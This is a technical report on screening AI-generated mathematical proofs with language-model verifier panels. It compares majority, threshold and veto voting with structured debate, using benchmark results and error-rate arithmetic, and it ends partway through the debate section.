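# Screening AI-generated mathematics with model votes and structured debate

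## What is screened and how a screen is scored

Screening AI-generated mathematics means using language models to sort machine-written mathematical claims so that human experts can focus on the ones most likely to be right. Models now write mathematics faster than people can check it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a single unreleased model. A few months earlier, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) had needed thirty specialist referees to grade thirty-nine solutions. The mathematician Henry Cohn warned in September 2026 that people who produce AI-generated solutions without verifying them shift substantial work onto the research community. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye et al., 2026) starts from this problem.

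A verifier is a language model that judges whether a claim is correct without access to a reference solution. The same model can change its verdict when it reads the same proof again, so screens often gather several judgments on each claim. A panel is a set of such judgments, which may come from different models, one model under different instructions, or repeated runs of one model. The panel may vote, or it may hold a structured debate, in which members answer one another's arguments in fixed rounds before a verdict. The screen then either passes the claim to an expert or discards it.

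### Three kinds of claim

The claim may be a final answer, a proof written in ordinary mathematical language, or a whole manuscript. A final answer is a number or a formula, which a simple program can check if the correct answer is known. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, credit much of the models' progress in mathematics to this automatic checking, because it reduces the resources needed for training. They also note that models often reach correct answers by flawed reasoning: assuming what they have to prove, testing small cases instead of giving an argument, adding assumptions to the problem, or inventing theorems.

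Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured how often a correct final answer comes with an invalid proof. They took problems from competitions that ask only for an answer, kept the responses in which a model had answered correctly, and had experts read the accompanying proofs. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on final answers. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, and only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, also concluded that for most models a correct short answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may show a smaller gap. Whatever its size, a final answer can show that a proof is wrong but not that it is right, because many bad arguments reach the correct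 number.

Proofs in ordinary language are harder to check because they leave things out, and a verifier has to decide which omissions a competent reader could fill. A formal proof, in a language such as Lean, avoids this problem because a computer program checks every step. A manuscript also has citations, attributions and usually several results that depend on one another. In the second First Proof batch, referees rejected one solution to a probability problem because of a false central lemma, which the solution had presented as a consequence of published work that does not seem to contain it. Three solutions to a geometry problem were mathematically sound but followed an earlier paper by Richard Schwartz without proper credit. A verifier that checks only the mathematics should pass all three, but a journal editor might not. A manuscript can also contain a false lemma that its author can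 repair without losing the main theorem. A yes-or-no verdict therefore needs a rule for what counts as a substantial error, meaning a real mistake that invalidates the proof, not a slip or a mistaken objection.

### A short proof with a reversed step

Dekoninck and colleagues print part of an argument by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, that shows how small a substantial error can look. With the omitted first step filled in, the aim is to prove that for positive numbers a, b and c with abc = 1,

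(a+b)/(a+b+1) + (b+c)/(b+c+1) + (c+a)/(c+a+1) ≥ 2.

The only tool is the fact that the arithmetic mean of positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean.

1. By that fact a + b + 1 ≥ 3∛(ab), so (a+b)/(a+b+1) = 1 − 1/(a+b+1) ≥ 1 − 1/(3∛(ab)). The other two fractions work the same way.
2. Adding the three bounds, and using abc = 1 to replace 1/∛(ab) by ∛c and so on, shows that the left side is at least 3 − (∛a + ∛b + ∛c)/3.
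3. By the same fact again, ∛a + ∛b + ∛c ≥ 3.
4. Therefore the left side is at least 3 − 3/3 = 2.

The first three steps are true, but the fourth reverses an inequality. If ∛a + ∛b + ∛c is at least 3, subtracting a third of it from 3 leaves *at most* 2. For a = 8, b = 1 and c = 1/8, the cube roots add up to 3.5, so the argument proves only that the left side is at least about 1.83.

The inequality is still true. Let a = x³, b = y³ and c = z³, so that xyz = 1. Since x³ + y³ ≥ xy(x + y), we get a + b + 1 ≥ xy(x + y + z), hence 1/(a+b+1) ≤ z/(x+y+z), and the three such terms add up to at most 1. So a verifier that tests numbers will never find a counterexample to the statement, and has to check the direction of one sign instead.

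The verifier receives plain text. In the simplest set-up tested in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), the model gets the problem, the proposed solution and a short instruction to accept the solution only if it is logically sound and reaches the correct final answer. It gets no reference proof or marking scheme. The model returns a written analysis and a one-word verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". For the proof above, a useful reply would give the verdict "incorrect", name the fourth step and explain the reversed sign. Naik and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, typically went wrong on flawed proofs in two ways. Sometimes it repeated the bad inference and approved it, and sometimes it supplied a missing argument itself and then passed the proof as if the author had included that argument.

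### False acceptance and false rejection

The false-acceptance rate is the share of invalid claims that the screen passes, and the false-rejection rate is the share of valid claims that it discards.

Most papers use the older terms "false positive" and "false negative", but they disagree about which class is positive. Naik and colleagues (April 2026) treat flawed proofs as the positive class, so their false negative is a flawed proof that was accepted. They report a false-negative rate of 0.14 for GPT-OSS-120B, queried twelve times with a set of eight instructions, which means that 14% of flawed proofs were accepted. Nie and colleagues (October 2026) treat valid solutions as the positive class, so when they hold the false-negative rate to 5%, the screen may reject at most 5% of valid proofs. The two rates measure different errors and can't be compared directly. From here on, this report uses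 "false acceptance" and "false rejection" for every figure, whatever terms its source used.

Three further measures combine the counts, and all of them take "valid" as the class of interest:

- Precision is the share of accepted claims that are valid.
- Recall is the share of valid claims that the screen accepts, which equals one minus the false-rejection rate.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the valid claims accepted and the invalid claims rejected.

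### What the expert has to read

How much work a screen leaves for the expert depends on both of its error rates and on the base rate, the share of valid claims among those that enter.

Suppose N claims enter. Let p be the base rate, t the share of invalid claims that the screen rejects, and f the false-rejection rate. Of the pN valid claims, pN(1 − f) survive. Of the (1 − p)N invalid ones, (1 − p)N(1 − t) get through as well. The expert reads both groups, and dividing the total by the number of valid survivors makes N cancel, which leaves the formula that Nie and colleagues use for review cost:

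readings per valid claim found = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − t) / (p(1 − f)).

The 1 is the valid claim itself, and the fraction counts the invalid claims that the expert reads along with it.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are valid, a base rate of 5%. Without a screen, an expert reads 20 claims for each valid one. A screen with a false-rejection rate of 5% passes 47.5 valid claims on average. If it also passes 40% of the 950 invalid claims, or 380, the expert reads 427.5 claims, which is nine for each valid one. If it passes only 10% of the invalid claims, or 95, the expert reads three for each valid one.

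The average number of proofs an expert must read to find one valid proof is one divided by the screen's precision, so it can be calculated from published precision figures. Mahdavi and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3-30B, five times on each of 204 competition proofs and took the majority verdict. Under a general instruction, it had a recall of 99.9% and a precision of 18.3%, or about five and a half readings per valid proof. Under a stricter instruction, precision rose to 57.6%, or about 1.7 readings, but recall fell to 87.1%. The stricter instruction saved most of the expert's time but rejected roughly one valid proof in eight.

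That loss barely changes the result of the formula. In the example with 10% of invalid claims passing, raising false rejection from 5% to 20% only increases the number of readings per valid claim found from 3 to about 3.4, although the screen now rejects ten of the fifty valid claims. A screen that let through only one easy valid claim would get a perfect score of one. Nie and colleagues therefore first set a ceiling on false rejection, such as 5%, and then compare screens by the share of invalid claims each rejects while staying under it. This order seems right where valid results are rare and losing one is a serious loss.

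Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when few claims are valid. In the same pool of 1,000 claims, a rule that rejects everything is 95% accurate but finds no valid claims. The screen that requires three readings per valid claim is only about 90% accurate, so a ranking by accuracy would put it below that useless rule. On the 292-proof test from the Open Proof Corpus, where 36% of the proofs are valid, rejecting everything would score about 64%, higher than the 61.4% Dekoninck and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1.

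Balanced accuracy fixes this fault, since rejecting everything scores 50% at any base rate, but it treats the two errors as equally bad. A screen with 5% false rejection and 10% false acceptance has a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, and so does a screen with 10% false rejection and 5% false acceptance. At a base rate of 5%, the second screen reduces the number of readings per valid claim found from three to about two, but it loses twice as many valid claims.

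Precision also does not carry over from a test set to a real stream of claims. In one of the sets that Nie and colleagues use, 37% of the solutions are valid. On that set, a screen that passes 40% of invalid claims and rejects 5% of valid ones would leave a reader about 1.7 claims to read for each valid one. If only 5% of the claims were valid, the same error rates would leave nine. The two error rates carry over better if real claims are about as hard to judge as the test claims, but that may not hold when the tests are mostly competition problems.

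### The test sets and their labels

All these measures need claims that someone has already judged valid or invalid. Most of these claims come from six expert-graded collections, several of which draw on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students, or on contests of similar difficulty.

- IMO-GradingBench, from Luong and colleagues, has 1,000 model-written proofs of Olympiad-level problems, which human experts scored from 0 to 7.
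- ProofBench has 429 proofs from recent competitions, which expert graders scored on a seven-point rubric.
- ProofArena has 204 proofs from three 2025 competitions with a simple valid-or-invalid label; most had at least two graders or official acceptance.
- Hard2Verify has 200 solutions by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 79 problems. Experts with doctoral-level training labelled each step, and a solution counts as valid only if every step is correct.
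- The Open Proof Corpus has 5,062 proofs by six models. Thirteen judges, all former IMO contestants or finalists in national selection, marked each proof correct or incorrect.
- First Proof consists of research problems with unpublished solutions. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, posed the first ten, and the second batch added ten more. Nie and colleagues assembled 94 human and machine solutions to these twenty problems, 35 of them valid, as FirstProof-Eval.

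Papers differ on the score a proof needs to count as correct. Naik and colleagues require the full 7 points in both IMO-GradingBench and ProofBench, while Mahdavi and colleagues also accept a 6 in ProofBench. A verifier that passes a 6-point ProofBench proof therefore commits a false acceptance under the first cutoff but is correct under the second. When Naik and colleagues reran their IMO-GradingBench comparison with a cutoff of 6, most models' scores shifted, but the main result held.

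The second First Proof batch used four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The top two counted as a pass. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. To separate minor from major revisions, the editors asked whether the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without anyone reviewing the fix. Two referees disagreed about a solution to a problem in computability theory, one asking for minor revisions and the other finding it essentially flawless, but both grades were passes. The first batch had no formal grading, only an informal consensus in online discussion.

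For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues had a second judge grade about 10% of the proofs, and the two judges agreed in 90.4% of cases. If each judge errs independently at rate e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which gives an e of about 5%. The true error rate could be higher, because the judges' errors are probably not independent. Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and an error that one careful reader overlooks is presumably easier for another to overlook too. When both miss it, they agree. After the first several hundred proofs, the judges also saw a list of possible problems generated by OpenAI's o4-mini. Their agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts did not change significantly afterwards, which is some reassurance that the list did not sway their grading.

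Label noise limits what a test can measure. Mahdavi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, by majority vote over eight runs, reached 87.7% accuracy on the corpus's test proofs, close enough to the human agreement rate that they consider the set unsuitable for ranking strong verifiers. They also showed that a rule that checks no mathematics can be right 65% of the time. The rule rejected every proof whose problem contained the word "triangle", accepted any other proof with a line of three hyphens, and rejected the rest. It reached that accuracy because models often fail at geometry and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with hyphens.

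A few wrong labels can noticeably change a verifier's measured false-rejection rate. The original Hard2Verify annotations marked 42 of the 200 solutions as valid. Nie and colleagues re-examined the set and relabeled five of those as invalid, which a human expert confirmed. One of the five concerned a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution claimed that every cut must then run all the way across. For a counterexample, take a square and split only its bottom half with a vertical cut, leaving the top half whole. The vertical cut stops in the middle of the square, where only two rectangles have a corner. A verifier that correctly rejected all five flawed proofs would have been scored under the old labels as falsely rejecting at least five of 42 valid solutions, or about 12%. The corrected set has 37 valid solutions, so a 5% ceiling allows only one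 false rejection.

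## The case for voting

The case for voting is that many separate judgments, counted by a good rule, provide most of the accuracy language models can offer as screeners, at low cost. No verifier has to read another's argument, so the calls can all run at once. A researcher who wants a stricter screen can recount the same votes under a stricter rule without paying for new ones.

The value of voting depends on how the votes are produced. Repeated runs of one model differ only because the model picks its words partly at random, so counting their votes removes some chance errors but not the errors the model makes every time. One model can also be given different instructions so that it looks for different faults. For example, one call might check that each theorem's conditions hold, while another looks for missing cases. Different models are trained differently and may therefore miss different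 errors. Papers tend to call all three methods an "ensemble", although the evidence for each is quite different.

### Voting rules and their arithmetic

A majority vote accepts a claim when more than half the panel accepts it. Suppose five verifiers each give the right verdict 80% of the time and err independently of one another. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942,

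so the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

This sum treats both kinds of error alike, and real verifiers seldom do. Suppose instead that each verifier accepts 20% of invalid proofs and rejects 10% of valid ones. A threshold vote accepts a proof if at least k of the five accept it. If a is the chance that one verifier accepts, the panel accepts with probability

Σ C(5, j) aʲ (1 − a)⁵⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 5,

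where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j verifiers out of five. Setting a = 0.2 gives the panel's false-acceptance rate. Setting a = 0.9 gives the share of valid proofs it accepts, and the rest are false rejections. The last column uses the earlier formula for review cost, with a base rate of 5%.

| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection | Readings per valid claim found |
|---|---|---|---|
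| One verifier alone | 20% | 10% | 5.2 |
| At least 2 of 5 accept | 26% | 0.05% | 6.0 |
| At least 3 of 5 (majority) | 5.8% | 0.9% | 2.1 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 8.1% | 1.1 |
| All 5 (veto vote) | 0.03% | 41% | 1.0 |

A veto vote rejects a proof if any member rejects it. Here it accepts 0.2⁵ of the invalid proofs, about 0.03%, but it also rejects 1 − 0.9⁵ of the valid ones, or 41%. If at most 5% of valid proofs may be rejected, majority voting is the best rule in the table. These figures all assume independent errors, but the errors of verifiers that share a model or much of their training data will not be independent.

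A weighted vote gives some verdicts more influence than others, and if the verifiers err independently, Bayes' rule determines the weights. An acceptance from one of the verifiers above multiplies the odds that the proof is valid by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and a rejection divides them by 0.8/0.1, or 8. At a base rate of 5%, the odds start at 1 to 19. Three acceptances and two rejections multiply them by about 1.4, so the chance that the proof is valid is still just 7%. With four acceptances and one rejection, it is 73%. When valid proofs are rare, a proof can therefore win a bare majority and still very probably be wrong. An expert with limited time would do better to read proofs in order of their vote counts, starting with the most accepted.

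The weights matter because some verdicts are more informative than others, and a plain count treats them all the same. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of proof writing and proof checking, found that GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. By the same calculation, a rejection from Opus 4.8 divides the odds that a proof is valid by about 10, while an acceptance multiplies them by only 1.6. For GPT-5.5, the factors are about 3.5 and 3.

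Majority voting does harm when verifiers accept most invalid proofs. Opus 4.8 accepts 62% of them, and five independent verifiers with its rates would pass 72% by majority. A veto vote would pass only 9%, but it would also reject 17% of valid proofs. The case for a veto is therefore strongest when models accept too readily.

Vote weights have to be learned from labelled proofs, and they are unreliable when the labelled set is small. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) trained a program to combine nine verifier outputs on geometry problems. The program scored 52.3%, against 59.3% for the best single verifier, because weak verifiers diluted the strong one and there was too little training data. Simple averaging did better, but the best combination of three Qwen2.5 verifiers with different seeds beat the best single one by only 1.2 points.

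### Repeated runs of one model

Majority voting over repeated runs barely improves the verdict on a single proof. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried it on 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench and found that performance hardly changed as the number of runs grew. They dropped it from their later experiments.

The result follows from arithmetic. If a model accepts a particular flawed proof in seven runs out of ten, a majority of five runs accepts it 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 runs accepts it 98% of the time. Extra runs make the panel's verdict more consistent, but they make it more accurate only for proofs that the model already judges correctly in more than half of its runs.

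Mahdavi and colleagues ran into this problem with a strong verifier, GPT-5 in its high-reasoning mode. They had it judge 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-OSS-120B, a much weaker model, had written the proofs, and all of them contained a critical error. GPT-5 accepted seven, or about 15%. (The paper gives its accuracy as 87.2%, but 41 correct verdicts out of 48 is 85.4%.) Taking a majority over five judgments did not solve the problem, and neither did adding a reference solution to the instruction. When a batch contains no valid claims, every claim that reaches the expert is wrong, even if the verifier accepts only 15% of them.

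A threshold above one half can do better than a majority. In *TCS-BENCH*, Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) accept a proof only if at least three of four runs of Gemini 3.1 Flash accept it. They report over 90% accuracy on 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs of research-level statements in theoretical computer science. The model also saw the published proof, so this result supports screening less than the accuracy suggests. They call the 100 proofs held out, but their description of the method suggests that they tuned the instruction on the same proofs, which would inflate the score.

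Repeated runs are more useful for selecting among several proofs of one problem than for screening a single proof. Mahdavi and colleagues had a model judge each candidate many times and picked the one with the highest average score. On 60 problems with eight candidate proofs each, selection improved up to about 32 judgments per proof and then levelled off. Selection only requires the scores to be in the right order. If a valid proof gets 31 of 32 votes and a flawed one gets 24, a majority vote passes both, but ranking them picks the valid one. Screening a single proof requires a fixed threshold because there are no other proofs to compare it with, and a threshold that works for one problem may fail on another.

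An alternative to judging each proof separately is to show a model two proofs at a time and ask which is better. For 16 candidates, a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons and comparing every pair takes 120, whereas judging each proof separately 32 times takes 512 calls. In tests, neither comparing every pair nor judging proofs separately was consistently better across models and data sets. One of the two data sets had only 29 problems, so a single problem moved the score by more than three percentage points.

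Mahdavi and colleagues then combined the methods on one Olympiad problem at the limit of GPT-OSS-120B's ability. They generated 256 proofs, cut them to 16 in a knockout tournament, and judged each remaining proof 32 times. That takes 752 calls, compared with 8,192 for judging all 256 proofs 32 times each. The procedure chose a correct proof half the time, while a tournament without this scaling never did. They call this single-problem result preliminary.

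They also noticed that at least one of the sampled judgments often identified the mistake. Instead of counting votes, they had the model compare its own judgments and choose the best one. On ProofArena this raised GPT-OSS-120B's precision from 46.3% to 54.5% and lowered its recall from 99.2% to 91.2%. The expert would read about 1.8 proofs for each valid one instead of 2.2, but the screen would reject about one valid proof in eleven instead of one in 120. If a minority of the judgments often identifies the mistake, a rule that lets the minority decide should catch more mistakes.

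### When one rejection is enough

Huang and colleagues tested three variants of their veto vote, pessimistic verification, in which a proof fails as soon as any check finds an error.

- In the simple variant, the model reads the whole proof n times in parallel.
- In the vertical variant, a program cuts the proof into chunks of at most k lines. Each call sees the whole proof but checks only one chunk, so together the calls check each line once.
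- The progressive variant starts with one check of the whole proof. If the proof passes, the model checks each half, then each quarter, and so on. A rejection at any stage ends the process. With n rounds a proof gets at most 2ⁿ − 1 checks, and a minimum chunk size stops the division early for short proofs.

The progressive variant rejects proofs with obvious errors early and reads only the remaining ones closely. On all 1,000 IMO-GradingBench proofs, a single reading by GPT-5-mini rejected 8.3% of valid proofs and accepted about 34% of invalid ones (the second figure is calculated from the published combined score). Three rounds of progressive checking lowered false acceptance to 18.4% but raised false rejection to 15.0%.

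The progressive variant was also much cheaper than repeated full readings. Huang and colleagues score verifiers by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of invalid proofs rejected. GPT-5-mini scored 0.78 with one reading, at 0.6 cents per proof. Twelve full readings with a veto scored 0.87 for 7.1 cents, while three progressive rounds scored 0.85 for 1.4 cents. With the smaller Qwen3-30B, one reading scored only 0.52, twelve full readings scored 0.77 for 1.75 cents, and the progressive variant scored 0.79 for half a cent.

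The veto also rejected far fewer valid proofs than it would have if the readings were independent. GPT-5-mini wrongly rejected 7.7% of valid proofs on the 300-proof subset. At that rate, twelve independent readings would produce at least one rejection for 62% of valid proofs. The veto's balanced F1 of 0.87 rules out a false rejection rate above 23%. The model evidently tends to reject the same valid proofs each time, so further readings add fewer new false rejections than independent ones would.

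Huang and colleagues argue that even the measured false rejections overstate the harm. They reviewed samples of proofs that the human graders had passed and the progressive method had rejected. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 8 of 10 rejections correctly identified a critical error the graders had missed. For GPT-5, 9 of 20 identified a critical error and another 9 identified minor errors. For Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were mistaken. The veto therefore suits models whose objections are usually sound and is risky with weaker ones. However, the samples are small, and the reviewers were testing their own method.

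Splitting a proof too finely can undo the gain. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B judge every step of each ProofBench proof and accepted only proofs whose steps all passed. This raised precision from 73.6% to 89.4% compared with judging whole proofs, but recall fell from 78.5% to 36.4% and overall accuracy dropped by four points. Each extra check adds a chance of rejecting a valid proof. If each check wrongly objects 3% of the time, twenty independent checks reject 46% of valid proofs. The wording of the verifier's instructions also matters. Huang and colleagues told their verifier to pass a chunk whose only faults were minor and easy to fix.

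Huang and colleagues also used the veto inside a system that writes a proof, checks it and revises it. On the six problems of the 2025 IMO, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points out of 42 without checking, 17 with twelve full readings per check, and 22 with progressive checking. Progressive checking also used about a quarter fewer tokens than the full readings. The researchers graded the proofs themselves. They report one attempt per method, so the gap between 17 and 22 could be partly luck.

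### Different instructions to one model

Naik and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for varying the instructions. They tested two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open-weight models (GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 with 35 and 122 billion). Each model judged proofs from IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench under three published instructions, with three runs of each.

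Balanced accuracy, averaged over all three instructions, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. The models differed more in self-consistency, the share of proofs on which all three runs agreed, with a gap of up to 25 points. The smaller models rejected valid proofs about as often as the frontier models did, but their false-acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher on average. Naik and colleagues wanted to know whether better instructions would help the smaller models find the errors they were missing.

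The researchers took 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, 140 of them flawed. GPT-5 Mini used the reference proof and marking scheme to annotate the error in each flawed proof, and the researchers checked 15 of these annotations. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then repeatedly rewrote a set of instructions so that, for every flawed proof, at least one would lead GPT-OSS-120B to the annotated error. A separate call checked that the error GPT-OSS-120B found matched the annotated one.

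The search ended with twelve instructions that together found all but 3 of the 140 errors. The strictest one, which tells the model to presume that the proof is wrong, found 108 by itself. The paper reports 3 missed errors (a 98% success rate) in the section that describes the experiment, but 5 (96%) in its introduction. One of the twelve instructions uses the model's tendency to fill gaps for the author by asking it to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed repairs.

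This result shows that GPT-OSS-120B can find nearly all of these errors when given a suitable instruction. It does not show how accurate a usable screen would be, because the search used the same 140 proofs it was scored on, and an error counts as found if any one of twelve calls finds it. If any one call could veto a proof, the set would reject many valid proofs, since some of its instructions individually rejected up to 37.3% of them. The instructions also worked less well with Qwen3.5-35B, which found only 90 of the 140 errors.

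Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search, this time for balanced accuracy, and used 400 further proofs to choose the final panel and its threshold. The panel makes twelve calls. Five use the same general grading instruction, and the other seven each use a different specialised one, such as checking the conditions of every theorem or comparing what the proof establishes with what the problem asks. A proof passes if at least eight of the twelve calls accept it.

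The panel improved all four open-weight models, by up to 9.1 points in balanced accuracy and 15.9 points in self-consistency. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B rose from 75.5% to 85.2% in balanced accuracy, ahead of both frontier models, and from 76.8% to 92.0% in self-consistency. Its 9.7-point gain in balanced accuracy exceeds the stated maximum of 9.1, which may refer to averages over the data sets. On IMO-GradingBench, the panel with GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected 14% of correct proofs, the lowest rate of any system compared there. It also wrongly accepted 14% of flawed proofs, compared with only 5% for a single call to GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting. ProofBench and ProofArena are the fairer tests, because 200 of the IMO-GradingBench proofs had guided the search.

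To check whether any twelve calls would do as well as the varied panel, Naik and colleagues ran the best single instruction twelve times, using the most favourable threshold, chosen after seeing the results. This did worse than the varied panel in both balanced accuracy and self-consistency, for both Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. A single call with all the instructions merged into one did about as well as an ordinary single call. This is good evidence that the variety matters, although the varied panel also benefited from a long search for instructions that work well together.

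The money spent on a panel of votes could instead pay for longer reasoning. On a subset of 400 proofs, the smaller models did better when they reasoned for longer, but the panel without extra reasoning generally did better still. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, which had higher balanced accuracy with one long call than with twelve short ones.

### Different models

Panels of different models have a weaker record than one might expect. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) built a panel from three inexpensive open-weight models by different developers: GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. He chose them partly because Gemma tended to pass too many proofs and DeepSeek too few, so a majority vote might balance out their errors. The judges had a reference solution, which made their task easier than screening proofs without one.

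On 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, the panel's majority vote matched the human pass-or-fail decision 85.5% of the time, the same rate as Claude Opus 4.7. The panel cost $1.73 for the whole set, and Opus cost $32.45. But GPT-OSS-120B alone reached 87.5% for $0.32. On all 1,000 proofs, DeepSeek was the best single judge. The error rates below are calculated from Grayzel's precision and recall figures for those 1,000 proofs.

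| Judge or rule | Agreement with human graders | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 28% | 5% |
| Majority of the three | 86.3% | 16% | 9% |
| All three must accept | 87.9% | 7% | 22% |

DeepSeek, the majority rule and the unanimous rule agree with the graders at similar rates, and the differences are within statistical noise. Their errors differ much more. Requiring all three judges to accept a proof cuts false acceptance by more than half compared with the majority rule, but more than doubles false rejection. Grayzel predicted that the unanimous rule would do best on 600 proofs he had set aside. It tied with the other panel rules, though it again had the highest precision, and the same trade-off appeared on ProofBench. The unanimous rule was also the most stable. Over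 four runs on the 200-proof sample, its agreement with the graders varied by about 0.9 points, compared with 2.2 to 2.4 for the less stable single judges.

Mahdavi and colleagues similarly found that, when selecting proofs, averaging the scores of different models generally did no better than using the best model alone. The one exception was a panel that included a small model trained on proofs from the same corpus as the test.

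A second model is more clearly useful when it judges work it did not write. Paparas and colleagues ran the same proof-writing system on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which solved 162 and 165 of 300 tasks, respectively. Flash then wrote eight critiques of Pro's proof for each task. If at most half of them judged the proof correct, the system submitted Flash's proof instead. This raised the total to 213, compared with 217 for a perfect choice between the two proofs. By those counts, exactly one of the two proofs was correct on 107 tasks, and the vote chose it on 103 of them. Results changed little across nearly the whole range of cutoffs. When Pro judged its own proofs, 93.4% of its acceptances were unanimous, so the vote count was little help in deciding which ones to trust. Both models come from Google, and an automatic grader rather than a human decided which proofs were correct.

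None of these studies shows whether different models work better than extra runs of the best one. A fair test would compare a panel of different model families with the same number of runs of the best single model, on the same proofs and with the best voting rule for each. No 2026 study appears to have done this. Grayzel comes closest, but he compares three-model votes with single calls, so three runs of DeepSeek under a unanimous rule might have done as well as the mixed panel.

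Chen, Xun and colleagues (2026) tested voting on final answers in *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?*, dividing a fixed number of samples between GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. If all of the first model's answers agreed, the system stopped. Otherwise, it sampled the second model and took a weighted vote, giving more weight to a model if its answers were consistent and it had done well in the past. With a limit of 16 samples, this method scored 79.7% on MathBench, a set of mathematics questions, compared with 75.3% for 16 samples from Gemini alone and 72.7% for 16 from GPT-4o mini alone. Stopping early also reduced the number of samples by about a third on average. With a limit of 15 samples, a three-model version beat six multi-agent systems, most of them debates, on four of six benchmarks and came second on the other two.

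These are old, small models, and the result may not carry over to proofs. Wrong final answers usually scatter over many values, so the correct answer can win with well under half the votes. But a proof is judged either correct or incorrect, so all the verifiers that miss an error vote the same way.

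## The case for structured debate

A vote records each verifier's verdict but not the reasons for it. If four verifiers accept a proof and a fifth finds that its second lemma fails for n = 1, a majority vote passes the proof, and the other four never see the objection. A rule that lets any verifier veto a proof would reject it, but nobody would check whether the objection was sound. Supporters of structured debate want verifiers to read and answer objections before the votes are counted. A sound objection should then convince the verifiers who missed the error, and a mistaken one should fail when someone asks for details.

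Structured debate requires more than good voting rules. At least one verifier must raise the right objection, because five verifiers who all miss an error have nothing to argue about. Whoever decides must also recognise a good objection and not be swayed by a confident reply.

### An illustration: a missing case

The following exchange is invented for illustration. The task is to find every function f on the real numbers that satisfies both f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(x)² = x² for all x and y. The submitted proof consists of taking square roots of the second condition, concluding that either f(x) = x for all x or f(x) = −x for all x, and checking that both functions work.

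The final answer is right, but the proof skips a case. The second condition only shows that f(x) is x or −x at each point, so the sign could change from point to point, as it does for |x|.

Suppose verifier A accepts the proof and verifier B objects. B offers |x| as a counterexample, because its square is x² but it is neither x everywhere nor −x everywhere. A replies that |x| is not a counterexample because it violates the first condition, since |1 + (−1)| = 0 while |1| + |−1| = 2. This reply is correct, and a careless judge might stop here. B concedes this and narrows the objection. The proof has to rule out a function with f(a) = a and f(b) = −b for some nonzero a and b, and B asks A to quote the line that does this.

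A finds no such line and offers an argument instead. By the first condition, f(a + b) would be a − b, which equals a + b only if b = 0 and equals −(a + b) only if a = 0. The argument is correct, but it is A's and does not appear in the proof. In a separate vote, nobody would have noticed A filling the gap. Naik and colleagues observed that GPT-OSS-120B tends to fill gaps in this way.

The judge now only has to check whether the submitted text rules out mixed signs, which is a much smaller job than grading the proof. The text does not rule them out. One line would repair the omission, so whether it is a substantial error still depends on the marking rule.

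### Opponents before a judge, and peers who revise

Researchers use "debate" for two different procedures. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the adversarial one in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems argue for and against an answer, and a human judge picks the winner, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

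Yilun Du and co-authors proposed the other procedure in 2023. Several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The procedure has no assigned sides and no judge. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Sedoc, Zhang and Foster ran a typical version with three copies and two rounds of revision, which takes nine calls per question.

The main weakness of peer revision for screening is that a verifier with a correct objection may drop it to conform when four others disagree. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) conclude in *Debate or Vote* that most of the gains credited to this kind of debate come from the majority vote it contains.

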